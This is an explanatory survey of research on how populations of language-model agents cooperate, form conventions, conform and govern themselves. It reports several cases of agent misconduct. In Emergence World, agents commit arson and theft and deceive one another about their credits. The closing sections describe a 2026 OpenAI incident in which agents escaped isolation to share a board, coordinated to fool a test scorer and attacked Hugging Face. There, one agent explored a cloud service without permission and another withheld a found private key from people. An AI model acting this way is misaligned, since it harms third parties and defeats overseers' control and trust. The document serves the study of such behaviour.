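| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
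| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The reasoning models did cooperate less. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning itself causes free-riding. The results for high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each come from a single run, while the others come from five. All the reasoning models were OpenAI's, so something else in their training may explain the gap. They are now well over a year old, so the experiment provides little evidence about the reasoning models of 2026.

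The models also used sanctions differently from people. In the human experiment that inspired this one, players punished 1.66 times for every reward. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Rewards may be enough when everyone is inclined to contribute, but a group that only gives rewards does little to deter an agent that plans to free-ride.

*Internal vs. External* (2026) similarly found that groups of agents that deliberated over their own rules were slow to adopt penalties against their members. An optimisation program searching for good rules from outside the group produced a rule telling agents to spend a token punishing anyone who had contributed less than 10.

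Punishment may not work on every model. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, found that costly punishment didn't make agents running on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, more cooperative, though it does so for people. These agents cooperated more when the prompt said that the game might continue indefinitely, but they didn't defect in a round they knew was the last. They seemed to respond to the kind of game they were in without working out its payoffs, so a fine that changes only the payoffs might have little effect on such agents. The newer models in the Cournot market did change their behavior, but they had received notices with instructions on what to do.

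### Five towns with the same laws

Akkil and colleagues tested written laws over a longer period by running five versions of Emergence World for 15 days each. Every version had ten agents with the same roles, laws and starting resources, in a town with more than 40 locations and 120 tools. In four versions, all the agents used the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, the agents used a mix of all four models.

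Each agent loses energy constantly and dies when it has none left. Recharging costs computing credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements and winning one another's votes. Any agent can propose a law, a penalty or the removal of another agent. A proposal needs the support of seven of the ten agents, so any four can protect one another from punishment. A separate system agent carries out the proposals that pass.

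The agents start with a five-article constitution that they can amend. Their prompts and tool descriptions label assault, theft and arson as criminal, but the agents can still use the tools for all three. No judge or police force imposes a standard penalty.

| Population | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | None | 32 | 18 |
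| Gemini | 10 | Rose throughout | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | Rose fast until all had died, within four days | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 | 0 |

Passing more laws didn't reliably mean less crime. The Gemini agents added 12 articles while their crimes kept rising. The Claude agents cast 98 percent of their votes in favour of proposals, but they committed no crimes, so there is no sign that their laws prevented any. Some of their laws came close to repeating their prompts. The resource strategist's role description called for an economy that punishes inaction, and on the first day this agent proposed an "inaction tax", which passed.

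The Claude agents obeyed the criminal law but deceived one another more often than the agents in any other town. They typically claimed to have no credits and to be about to shut down, when records showed they still had some. The figure of 18 overstates the number of separate schemes, because the same lie told to five agents counts five times. The Grok and GPT-5-mini agents also had less time to deceive anyone before they died.

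In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, while the third committed three. Grok agents broke the law in 0.4 percent of their actions there, compared with 4.6 percent in their own town. Another agent burned down one Claude agent's home twice, and the Claude agent then threatened that agent and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on its neighbours.

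The researchers ran each version several times but don't state how many. General outcomes, such as the collapse of the Grok town, recurred across runs, but the exact counts and the comparison between 4.6 and 0.4 percent come from a single run of each version. The prompts also listed punching among the ways to gain influence, even though they described violence as criminal, and instructed the "conflict mediator" to manufacture conflict. The crime rates are therefore weak evidence about agents doing ordinary office work.

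Press accounts went further than the paper. In *Research simulation*, Riethmüller reported 683 crimes in the Gemini town and suspected "mafia-like structures". The paper describes constant conflict and destruction of property there but no organised crime. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) described two agents that fell in love, one that voted to delete itself, and a burned police station. The paper records many cases of arson but none of these episodes. Shaastra also reported that society broke down in every town but one, although all ten Gemini agents survived and kept voting.

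### A proposal with votes and an arbiter

The design of IKHOS, the proposed experiment with four agents from different developers, avoids some of these problems. Its agents have no destructive tools and vote on what counts as fair use of their shared pool of "attention". Under quadratic voting, casting n votes on one issue takes n² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit and three take 9. An agent can show that it cares strongly about one issue, but only by giving up influence over other issues.

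The designer plans to record who complains to the arbiter, about what, and how each case ends, which would help fill the gap in evidence about arbiters. But the arbiter and one of the four agents run on Claude models, so the arbiter might favor that agent even though the designer hides the agents' models from it.

Each cycle is meant to last 30 days, with 14 for the agents to settle in and 16 for observation. The designer will report no findings about the agents if changes to the software explain more than 30 percent of the patterns observed in a cycle. Two trial runs produced weak signals, with an average confidence of 0.425, below the threshold of 0.5. As of October 2026, there appear to be no published results from a full cycle. Even a cycle with many disputes would be only one case.

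### Stating a rule and enforcing it

Before language models, researchers studying software agents distinguished enforcement, which detects and punishes a forbidden act, from regimentation, which makes the act impossible. Emergence World uses regimentation for many of its tools. For example, if an agent tries to vote away from the town hall, the software rejects the vote whatever the agent argues. Its creators could have blocked arson the same way, but they wanted to see what agents would do if given the choice.

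Agents can also mistake a written rule for an enforced one. In *Internal vs. External*, one group required minimum contributions and declared that any shortfall would be "automatically adjusted", but nothing in the simulation made the adjustment. The agents read the rule and decided whether to follow it.

Rehm let agents in the fishery write laws as short Python programs. The simulation checked that each program was valid, the agents voted on it, and approved laws ran in every later round. When the lake stayed productive, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose by 22.5 percentage points, to 75 percent. The advantage disappeared under the harshest scarcity, where agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then voted them down.

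In the computing example, the scheduler can limit A to its share but can't stop A from exaggerating its needs. A rule against exaggeration works only if someone checks A's claims and A can't escape the penalty by changing its name.

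## What social patterns form when agents interact for a long time?

Agents can also form conventions, which are unwritten habits that each agent follows because the others do. If agent A happens to run its heavy jobs in the morning, agent B may start running its own in the afternoon, though the reverse might have worked just as well. Each then has a reason to keep to its schedule as long as the other does.

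### How a convention forms

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how social conventions form among agents using the naming game, which researchers had already tried on people. They repeatedly paired two agents at random from a group of 24 running on the same model. Each agent in a pair chose one letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't, with no reward for the whole group settling on one letter. The agents could see what had happened in their own last five games, but they weren't told that their partners changed or that a larger group existed.

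Groups on all four models settled on a single letter, and three of the models did so within 15 rounds. Agents almost always kept their letter after matching their partner and switched after failing to match. A letter that was slightly more common by chance therefore produced more matches, and more agents switched to it until everyone used it. Groups of 200 agents converged about as quickly.

Each model's groups favoured certain letters, although all ten were equally good. Sometimes the individual agents already had a preference. When they could pick from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with A. But groups also developed preferences that their members lacked at the start. When the only choices were Q and M, agents on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first game, which is consistent with chance, and 56.3 percent of the time by the third.

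The difference came from how the agents responded to their own history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 84.8 percent of cases. When the letters were swapped, so that it had played Q against M and then M against Q, it chose Q next in only 45.1 percent of cases. An operator who tests agents one at a time, with empty memories, would miss this bias.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also started groups in which every agent used the same letter, then added agents that always played the other. Laboratory work with people suggests that a committed minority of about 25 percent can overturn a convention. Among the agents, the threshold ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 to 67 percent with Llama 2. The letters that groups favoured were harder to displace, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their less favoured letter without outside pressure. These models are old,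 but the range is so wide that an operator shouldn't assume one model's threshold applies to another. An owner with several copies of one agent could use them as the committed minority, much as it could use them to cast extra votes.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training texts and reproduced the known result. When they described the game to a model, it identified a coordination game and advised repeating whatever had just worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that every model they asked identified the game as one with a single partner. In a larger group, agents that stuck to their first match would obstruct agreement, because different pairs start with different letters. Agents also can't learn from training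 texts which letter will win, and those texts can't explain why a committed minority can overturn it.

This is good evidence against the idea that the agents followed a script for the whole group, but it doesn't show where their habit of switching after a failure came from. If they learned it from texts about such games, they may be slower to form conventions in less familiar situations. The letters also had no value of their own, whereas agents A and B might both prefer the morning. Lee and colleagues raise the related limitation that the agents were otherwise alike and had little individual interest to pursue.

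### Agreement among 1,000 agents

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), a ScienceAlert news article from August 2026, covers a paper in the journal *Science Advances*. An early version of that paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), had been public for almost two years, so the agents in the headline ran on older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

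In each simulation, half the agents started with one meaningless option and half with the other. The program then picked agents at random, showed each one all the others' current choices, and prompted it to choose again. The agents had no memory and gained nothing by agreeing.

De Marzo and colleagues described the result with one formula. Let m be the lead of the first option, which is the difference between the two camps divided by the size of the group. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option and 20 the second, m is 0.2. The chance that an agent chooses the first option is then

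P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and β is the "majority force", the strength of an agent's tendency to follow the majority. With β at 0, the agent chooses at random. With a lead of 0.2, it joins the majority 60 percent of the time if β is 1 and 77 percent of the time if β is 3.

The formula also explains why large groups have more trouble agreeing. Even when everyone agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), or 0.25 percent if β is 3. At that rate, a group of 50 usually has no dissenters, but a group of 1,000 has two or three at any time, so it rarely agrees completely. Full agreement among N agents requires a β of roughly ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows.

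The estimated limit on group size for full agreement is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. These limits depend on a strict definition of agreement, which excludes a group with 997 of 1,000 agents on the same side. The early version of the paper also reports only one timed run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents. Groups broke up into smaller ones because the simulation split any group that failed to agree, not because agents chose to leave.

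Öz compares these sizes with the 150 to 300 people who can form a stable social group, according to a disputed estimate. But she warns that people in such groups have relationships and shared goals. These agents only read a list of choices. As Giordano De Marzo told her, the results don't show "that agents can already work together on complex tasks".

### When the majority is wrong

Following the majority can also keep a group in a position that it would not otherwise have reached. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions. They added a second number, h, for the model's own leaning:

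P = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

A leaning h of 0.2 towards an opinion has the same effect on an agent as seeing a 60 to 40 majority for it. If β is 2, a large group can get stuck on the opposite opinion as long as h is below about 0.27.

In one example, 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, chose "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" whenever they started evenly divided. When 45 of the 50 started with "biological sex classification", almost every group kept it. But groups running on the same model always returned to "renewable energy" from "fossil fuels", and groups running on Llama 3.1 8B never got trapped on the first pair. Gemma groups could get trapped on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with 30 percent for ChatGPT groups. De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped groups misaligned, meaning only that they held the opposite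 of the opinion they would reach from an even start.

Outsiders can also push a group into such a state and then leave. When 35 stubborn agents joined the 50 Gemma agents, the group changed its position on the first pair and kept the new one after the stubborn agents left. Even 225 stubborn agents couldn't do this for the energy question. The 35 agents made up 41 percent of the enlarged group, although De Marzo and colleagues warn that small numbers of agents can tip a group. The regular agents had no memory. An agent with a record of its earlier position and the reasons for it might return to that position.

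Models follow a wrong majority much less often when a question has a correct answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open models questions on subjects from line lengths to science, and showed them seven scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. They measured how often a model dropped its own answer for the wrong one. In some tests, they also told the model that the peers belonged to its own group or to another group. The groups were AI systems and people, different model families, or an arbitrary "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The figures for people come from an experiment Abrams and colleagues published in 1990.

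| Who gives the wrong answer | People who conform | Models that answer at once | Models that reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers without a group label | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Peers from the same group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Peers from another group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The models therefore conformed less than people did, and reasoning halved their conformity to unlabelled peers. Group labels also affected their conformity, though less than for people. The meaningless colours reduced conformity the most, to 4.2 percent when the peers belonged to the other colour. Models did not discount wrong answers from people in this way.

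In Solomon Asch's classic experiment, a single dissenter who gave the right answer reduced people's conformity from about 32 to 5.5 percent. A correct dissenter had much less effect on the models, and conformity even rose to 21.4 percent when the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and the dissenter to the other. In a federation that labels agents by team or developer, a correct objection from the other team could therefore make agents more likely to accept the wrong answer. Asking agents to reason before they answer removes most of this effect, and an operator could also hide the labels.

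In the GPT-4o tests in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents with more connections were more accurate on average, but an early mistake could also spread more easily. Agents that gave more weight to their own judgement generally did better.

### Why copies repeat one another's mistakes

Agents need to see one another's choices to conform, but copies of a model can make the same choice without contact. For example, 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents did so when they named their branches of the code. In a writing workshop where Anthropic gave no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents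 could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Two agents can differ in their model, the harness around it and the text in their context. If all three are the same, the agents will usually do much the same thing. Suppose 30 agents each have a 5 percent chance of misreading an instruction. If their errors are independent, one or two agents misread it on average, and the others can correct them. If the agents behave identically, the average number of errors is the same, but 5 percent of the time all 30 misread the instruction and none can notice the mistake.

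A choice that works for one agent can harm the whole group when every agent makes it. Asking for access many times a second may get one agent's job through sooner, but when all of Anthropic's agents did this, the queue accepted only about one request in 20,000. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents settled on one strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward. Programmers often prevent jams like the one in the queue by making each program wait a random time before retrying, which works even if the programs are identical.

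Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and often different developers. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on good practice, though how well they use it depends on their instructions and the model.

### Deciding whom to believe

Mythos 5 did best both in Anthropic's test with a lying source and in its test of groups whose members held different facts. In the lying-source test, Anthropic compared the agents with two simple strategies, one that averages all the reports and one that ignores a source once two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the best possible score. But if one agent in a federation is the only source on some matter, the others can't catch it lying by comparing reports.

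The group test is hard because the facts that everyone knows can point to the wrong answer. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same two good things about the first candidate, and each knows one different good thing about the second. The first candidate looks better to each agent, but if they share everything they know, the second wins four to two. In Anthropic's version, groups on every model except Mythos 5 did worse than a coin toss. Groups of people make the same mistake because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

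When one report contradicts the others, an agent needs to distrust it if its source is lying but take it seriously if its source knows something the other sources don't. Telling agents to be more sceptical would therefore help in one test and do harm in the other. Anthropic points out that people rely on institutions to handle this problem. A court, for example, discounts testimony from someone with a stake in the outcome but will still hear a lone witness.

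Persistent agents could record which colleagues had been right. But the members of Anthropic's groups all shared the goal of finding the correct answer, whereas an agent with its own goal might withhold a decisive fact. Groups in a federation could therefore do worse than Anthropic's groups.

### Which agents keep talking to each other

Interest in the social behavior of language-model agents grew with *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023), in which 25 agents lived in a virtual town. Researchers have often described a single run of such a simulation, which can't show whether the same things would happen again. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the same world ten times from the same starting point.

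The world had 50 agents, all running the same Qwen 3.5 model. Each had a written persona and a memory that it updated itself. They had no task, and could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group chats with anyone they liked. At set times, the researchers copied every agent and tested the copies outside the world, so the tests didn't influence what happened inside it.

In all ten worlds, the agents first contacted many others and then dropped most of them. In a given hour, more than half of the pairs that had recently begun talking stopped, and a silent pair had only a 1.4 percent chance of resuming. A few pairs kept talking, and Alisch and colleagues call a pair "sustained" after seven straight hours of contact. Sustained pairs were still in contact an hour later 81 percent of the time, so these relationships lasted for hours rather than weeks.

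Some pairs of agents formed in several worlds, more often than chance would predict. Sociable agents would meet again more often anyway, so Alisch and colleagues also compared the pairs with those in random networks where each agent kept its number of sustained partners. Pairs still recurred more often than in those networks.

Similar personalities did not explain which pairs lasted. How the agents expressed themselves in their first two hours of contact was a better sign. The researchers measured this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. On average, 4.2 percent of pairs in contact became sustained in a given hour. The rate was about 24 percent higher for pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions, and up to 41 percent lower for mismatched pairs. But for new pairs, adding these measurements did not improve on predictions based on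 how much the two agents talked.

The general pattern recurred more consistently than the details. Across the ten worlds, 32 of 37 measurements were stable, and groups with other personas or models often formed broadly similar networks. However, the original setup was the only one in which the same pairs recurred more often than sociability explains. The link between first contact and lasting pairs appeared with two other sets of personas and in one world with another model, but not in ten worlds of Llama 4 Scout agents. An operator can therefore expect agents to narrow their contacts, but can't count on predicting which pairs will form.

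Alisch and colleagues also swapped personas or memories between 20 pairs of agents. Either swap moved an agent's behaviour about 60 percent of the way towards the other agent's, with memory having a slightly larger effect. Copies of one model should therefore become less alike as they accumulate different memories. The agents had nothing to divide among themselves, though, so the experiment can't show whether a pair in a federation would help each other at the expense of the rest.

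### Do agents on Moltbook influence one another?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looks for signs of social influence on Moltbook, a social network for agents that had about 2.6 million registered accounts. The paper defines socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction with other agents, beyond the drift that would have happened without it.

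They first tested whether posts were becoming more alike. A program turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar posts got similar numbers. The daily average soon became almost constant, but individual posts remained very different from one another. The vocabulary also kept changing, as new phrases appeared and old ones disappeared at a steady rate. The site was therefore not turning into an echo chamber. The steady average is weak evidence of any other pattern, because with tens of thousands of posts a day it would barely move unless the overall mix of topics changed.

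Li and colleagues found that individual agents hardly adapted. Their posts did not respond to feedback from the community or become more like those of the agents they interacted with. No account stayed influential for long, and agents didn't agree on who was influential, sometimes naming figures that did not exist. Li and colleagues conclude that many agents and frequent contact are not enough to produce socialisation, and they attribute the lack of stable structure to the agents having no shared memory.

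This conclusion depends on who wrote the posts. Li and colleagues treat every participant as an agent, with no people involved, but Lee and colleagues could not establish how far users prompt what their agents post. An agent could look unresponsive because its user keeps steering it back to one topic, or look influenced because its user told it to join a popular discussion. The results therefore describe the accounts on the site more reliably than the agents behind them.

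They also don't show that agents are immune to influence in general. The Grok agents in Emergence World committed far fewer crimes among other models than among themselves. Agents in a federation would depend on one another for resources, which would give them more reason to react to one another than to a comment on a website.

### Culture in shared records

A group can also keep knowledge outside its members' memories. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) describes TerraLingua, a simulated world where agents search for energy and have limited lifespans. They can leave written artefacts that remain after they die and that later agents can read, change or extend.

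Some artefacts marked routes or food, while others helped agents organise. In one run, early greetings developed into lists of shared projects, then rules for sharing energy, and finally a "coordination master plan". Agents also assigned roles according to their personalities, so one focused on safety and another on exploration. In another run, an agent posted an order for everyone to report to a certain place, and others replied with a "Freedom Manifesto". One agent left a false warning about food to keep competitors away.

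Cognizant describes striking examples in its post but doesn't say how common they were or what happened in worlds without artefacts. The agents also knew they would die, so it isn't surprising that many wrote farewells. Cognizant used an automated observer to reconstruct how one artefact led to another, and some of these connections may be the observer's interpretation.

Even so, shared records could be useful in a federation. If A and B wrote down that A uses the morning and B the afternoon, a replacement for A could follow the arrangement without working it out again. Anyone who can edit the record can also change the arrangement, as the false food warning suggests, so the operator should keep a history of who wrote what.

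### When is a shared habit a norm?

Suppose A leaves the afternoon to B every day for a month. A may do so because it gains nothing by competing, because it copies what it did the day before, or because both agents believe B has a right to the afternoon. Only the last is a norm, a rule that agents expect one another to follow and that brings disapproval or a penalty when broken. The difference matters when A has a new reason to take the afternoon.

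*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) argues that researchers often treat matching behaviour as proof of a norm, even though agents can behave alike without sharing one. It proposes asking each agent privately what it thinks others typically do (its empirical expectation) and what it thinks they ought to do (its normative expectation).

They tested this with 12 agents in groups of four, using a public goods game like the one Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran. Each agent received 10 tokens per round for 20 rounds and got back only 0.4 tokens for each one it contributed. After each round, the agents reported what they thought others typically gave and what they considered acceptable. The researchers also varied whether agents could discuss their choices and whether they could avoid partners who gave little. They used four small models, including GPT-4o-mini.

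Both kinds of expectation became more uniform over time, but agents agreed more about what others did than about what they ought to do. An agent that gave less than it considered acceptable tended to give about 0.2 tokens more in the next round for each token of shortfall, which is some evidence that normative expectations affected behaviour. GPT-4o-mini showed no such effect and reported no normative expectation about a quarter of the time. When the researchers disrupted the groups with adversarial agents, expectations recovered faster than contributions, so measuring only one of them would have been misleading.

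Discussion was far more effective than partner choice at getting low contributors to conform. But simply asking agents about their expectations raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens on all four models. The researchers included the agents' answers in later prompts, so the questions may have helped create the norm they were meant to detect. The answers may also be just plausible text about fairness.

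An operator could avoid influencing the agents by putting the questions to copies of them outside the world, as Alisch and colleagues did with their tests. The operator could ask a copy of B whether A ought to leave the afternoon to B, then let A take the afternoon once and see whether B objects and whether the other agents side with B. The same test would help investigate the norms reported on the unplanned message boards of 2026, where the evidence so far comes from what agents wrote and did.

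## What did agents do when they found one another without being told to?

The best-documented of these boards appeared in July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI. Agents that the company meant to isolate from one another found a shared place to write. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

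*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

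The record of the board is nearly complete. The investigators could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the transcripts. But OpenAI had selected most of these transcripts by searching for signs of the board, so we can learn little from them about the tens of thousands of other agents in the same tests.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked samples of the results. These agents made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. About 5 percent of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on a single internal research model, so this is mostly a case study of one model at one company.

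### A shared goal and a shared mistake

In a test called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks soon worked out how to get the flag without using the weakness. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject the answer. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript already contained a flag obtained this way.

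Hundreds of agents with different tasks were therefore all looking for a way to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

These agents had compatible goals, so the board is better evidence about coordination than about conflict. Agents in a federation would have to agree on procedures while wanting different outcomes.

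### Names, formats and mailboxes

The first message was a request for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier, but this newer one soon became much more popular.

Agents usually named themselves after their tasks. Several could have the same task, so they added letters to tell themselves apart, as 23619B, 23619E and 23619F did. A typical message included the sender, the addressee, the time, a request and a label to use in the reply. The sender could then find replies by searching for that label in a long public list.

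Nearly every message began with "zz". The agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so this prefix put messages at the top. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the founder of the board got the idea from an existing entry that happened to start with the same letters. Unlike the letters in the naming game, which were all equally good, "zz" had a practical advantage over most alternatives. That may be why no agent replaced it.

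Mailboxes took longer to catch on, and agents apparently invented them twice. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a folder for messages addressed to it and announced this on the board, but nobody wrote in it. About five hours later, 23619E had trouble with the length of the main list and created its own inbox, apparently without knowing about the earlier attempt. In its reasoning, it described the inbox as a new convention.

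A few minutes later, 23619E wanted to write to 23619B, found that it had no inbox, and went back to the main list. 23619B took around five hours to use the new inbox, then created its own. Another agent then saw a third agent's inbox and within about seven minutes had copied the idea, creating an inbox that eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, the investigators' software had counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes.

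The first attempt failed because an inbox is useless to its owner until someone else writes in it. The agent that succeeded had a partner working on the same task and a reason to keep writing to that partner. The chains of thought also show an agent deciding to copy what it had seen, whereas the posts on Moltbook couldn't show why accounts behaved alike.

### A coordinator that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent complained in its reasoning about "too many duplicate efforts" and started assigning work.

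This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, or about 10 percent of those on the board while it was active. Its share was roughly 20 percent on 9 July and fell to 5 percent by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Wijk and colleagues warn that these percentages are uncertain because they compare counts made in two different ways. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator, sometimes through other agents.

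Nobody had given it any authority. Its budget and the founder's notes probably helped, since other agents could expect it to know the history of a project and to be there when they finished. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, by contrast, telling one agent to act as CEO made little difference to how the swarm performed.

Together, the agents did some things that one agent probably couldn't have done alone, but by 13 July they still had no general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The coordination also depended on a few agents staying active. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the board shut them down. The 11 agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had rated as the attack's main coordinators were all inactive by then, and activity fell sharply.

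### Settling disputes without an arbiter

The agents developed a small vocabulary for managing things they shared. The "owner" of a file or project was responsible for it and could expect others not to change it. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed, and VETO or STOP to object to a plan. About 3,800 messages dealt with this kind of coordination.

One team used these rules to resolve a problem with a shared file it had prepared. Only agent B had the right to change the file, but the file disappeared and B didn't respond. (The lettered agents here are members of this team, not the two agents that share computing time.) Agent D had a copy but wasn't sure whether breaking the single-writer rule to restore it was worse than leaving the file missing.

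D then worked through the problem much as a careful official might:

1. It tested its copy to make sure it worked.
2. It considered the team's views. Some members had wanted to wait, but the consensus was to go ahead.
3. It looked for a precedent and found that agent C had once waited for a set time before making an emergency replacement.
4. It announced a countdown so that others could object.
5. When nobody vetoed the plan, it restored the file.

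When B eventually returned, it thanked D for taking over. D had broken the ownership rule but had given B and the others a chance to stop it. The team also had little reason to disagree, because everyone wanted the file back.

Another agent used a similar procedure for a riskier action but gave the others too little time to object. It said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed the action, and allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Agents read the board between other tasks, so few were likely to see the proposal in time. Nobody answered, and the agent treated the silence as permission.

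Some agents also ignored the rules. One agent found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, and it planned to change everything back and post VETO. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), another agent complains that a peer's automatic updates are blocking a queue and that the peer has ignored requests to pause. The investigators found plenty of frustration in such cases but describe no regular penalty for ignoring a HOLD.

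With no arbiter, agents relied on ownership, precedent, consensus and the absence of a veto. Some treated the board as an authority. One agent found a private key and asked the board to contain the problem, but didn't tell a person. Another had gained access to a cloud service and reasoned that it could explore because the board hadn't prohibited this. Neither the board nor anyone on it had the right to permit this.

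Agents with opposing goals could easily abuse these procedures. In the computing example, A could post a HOLD on the scheduler whenever B needed it, or announce a takeover with a 40-second countdown while B was busy. An arbiter could help by setting a minimum notice period and deciding who owns what.

### Proving who sent a message

HOLD and GO messages are only useful if agents know who sent them, but anyone on the board could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as someone else and set off an unwanted response. Another worried that a peer might impersonate others deliberately.

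Within about half an hour of the admission, an agent called CDA began signing its messages. It published a public key, a number that others can use to check a signature, and kept the matching private key secret. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so others could tell whether a later message came from the agent that had published the public key. They still couldn't tell who that agent was, because nothing tied the public key to an identity outside the board.

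At least 19 agents posted keys that morning, all within about two and a half hours, and they signed 429 messages by the end of the day. CDA, an important coordinator at the time, signed 90 of them. Another agent planned to save its signature for high-stakes approvals. The scheme spread much faster than mailboxes had, perhaps because the impersonation had just shown everyone why they needed it.

At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so a forgery might have fooled it. A later group of agents found the board after 13 July and adopted the practice. Like the written artefacts in TerraLingua, the board preserved a technique for later agents.

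Signatures would help a federation's arbiter work out who had promised what. But they wouldn't show which agents share an owner, since each copy could have its own key.

### Agents that risked their own runs

Some experiments could help other agents but might ruin the run of the agent that tried them. The coordinator assigned long-running agents as recruiters, and they looked for volunteers with little budget left. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

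In an early case, one agent urged another to try something that might crash it permanently. The second agent agreed, announced the experiment, and never posted again. Over the next ten minutes, other agents sounded increasingly worried and eventually warned everybody not to repeat the experiment.

Recruiters could also be insistent. One agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. A peer replied that the volunteer was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The volunteer reasoned that its instinct was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have gone ahead, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm this.

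Another agent agreed to end its run early even though it had a very large budget left. It had at first worried about giving up its own chance of success, but then decided that this chance was already close to zero. It was wrong, because a poisoned agent already had an answer that would have passed. The agents had all accepted the same mistaken account of the scorer, so they thought they lost nothing by making real sacrifices.

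The agent that first proposed one type of experiment later prepared a more ambitious version for itself, but removed it minutes before submitting its work. It had concluded that the benefit was too small to justify the risk to its own task.

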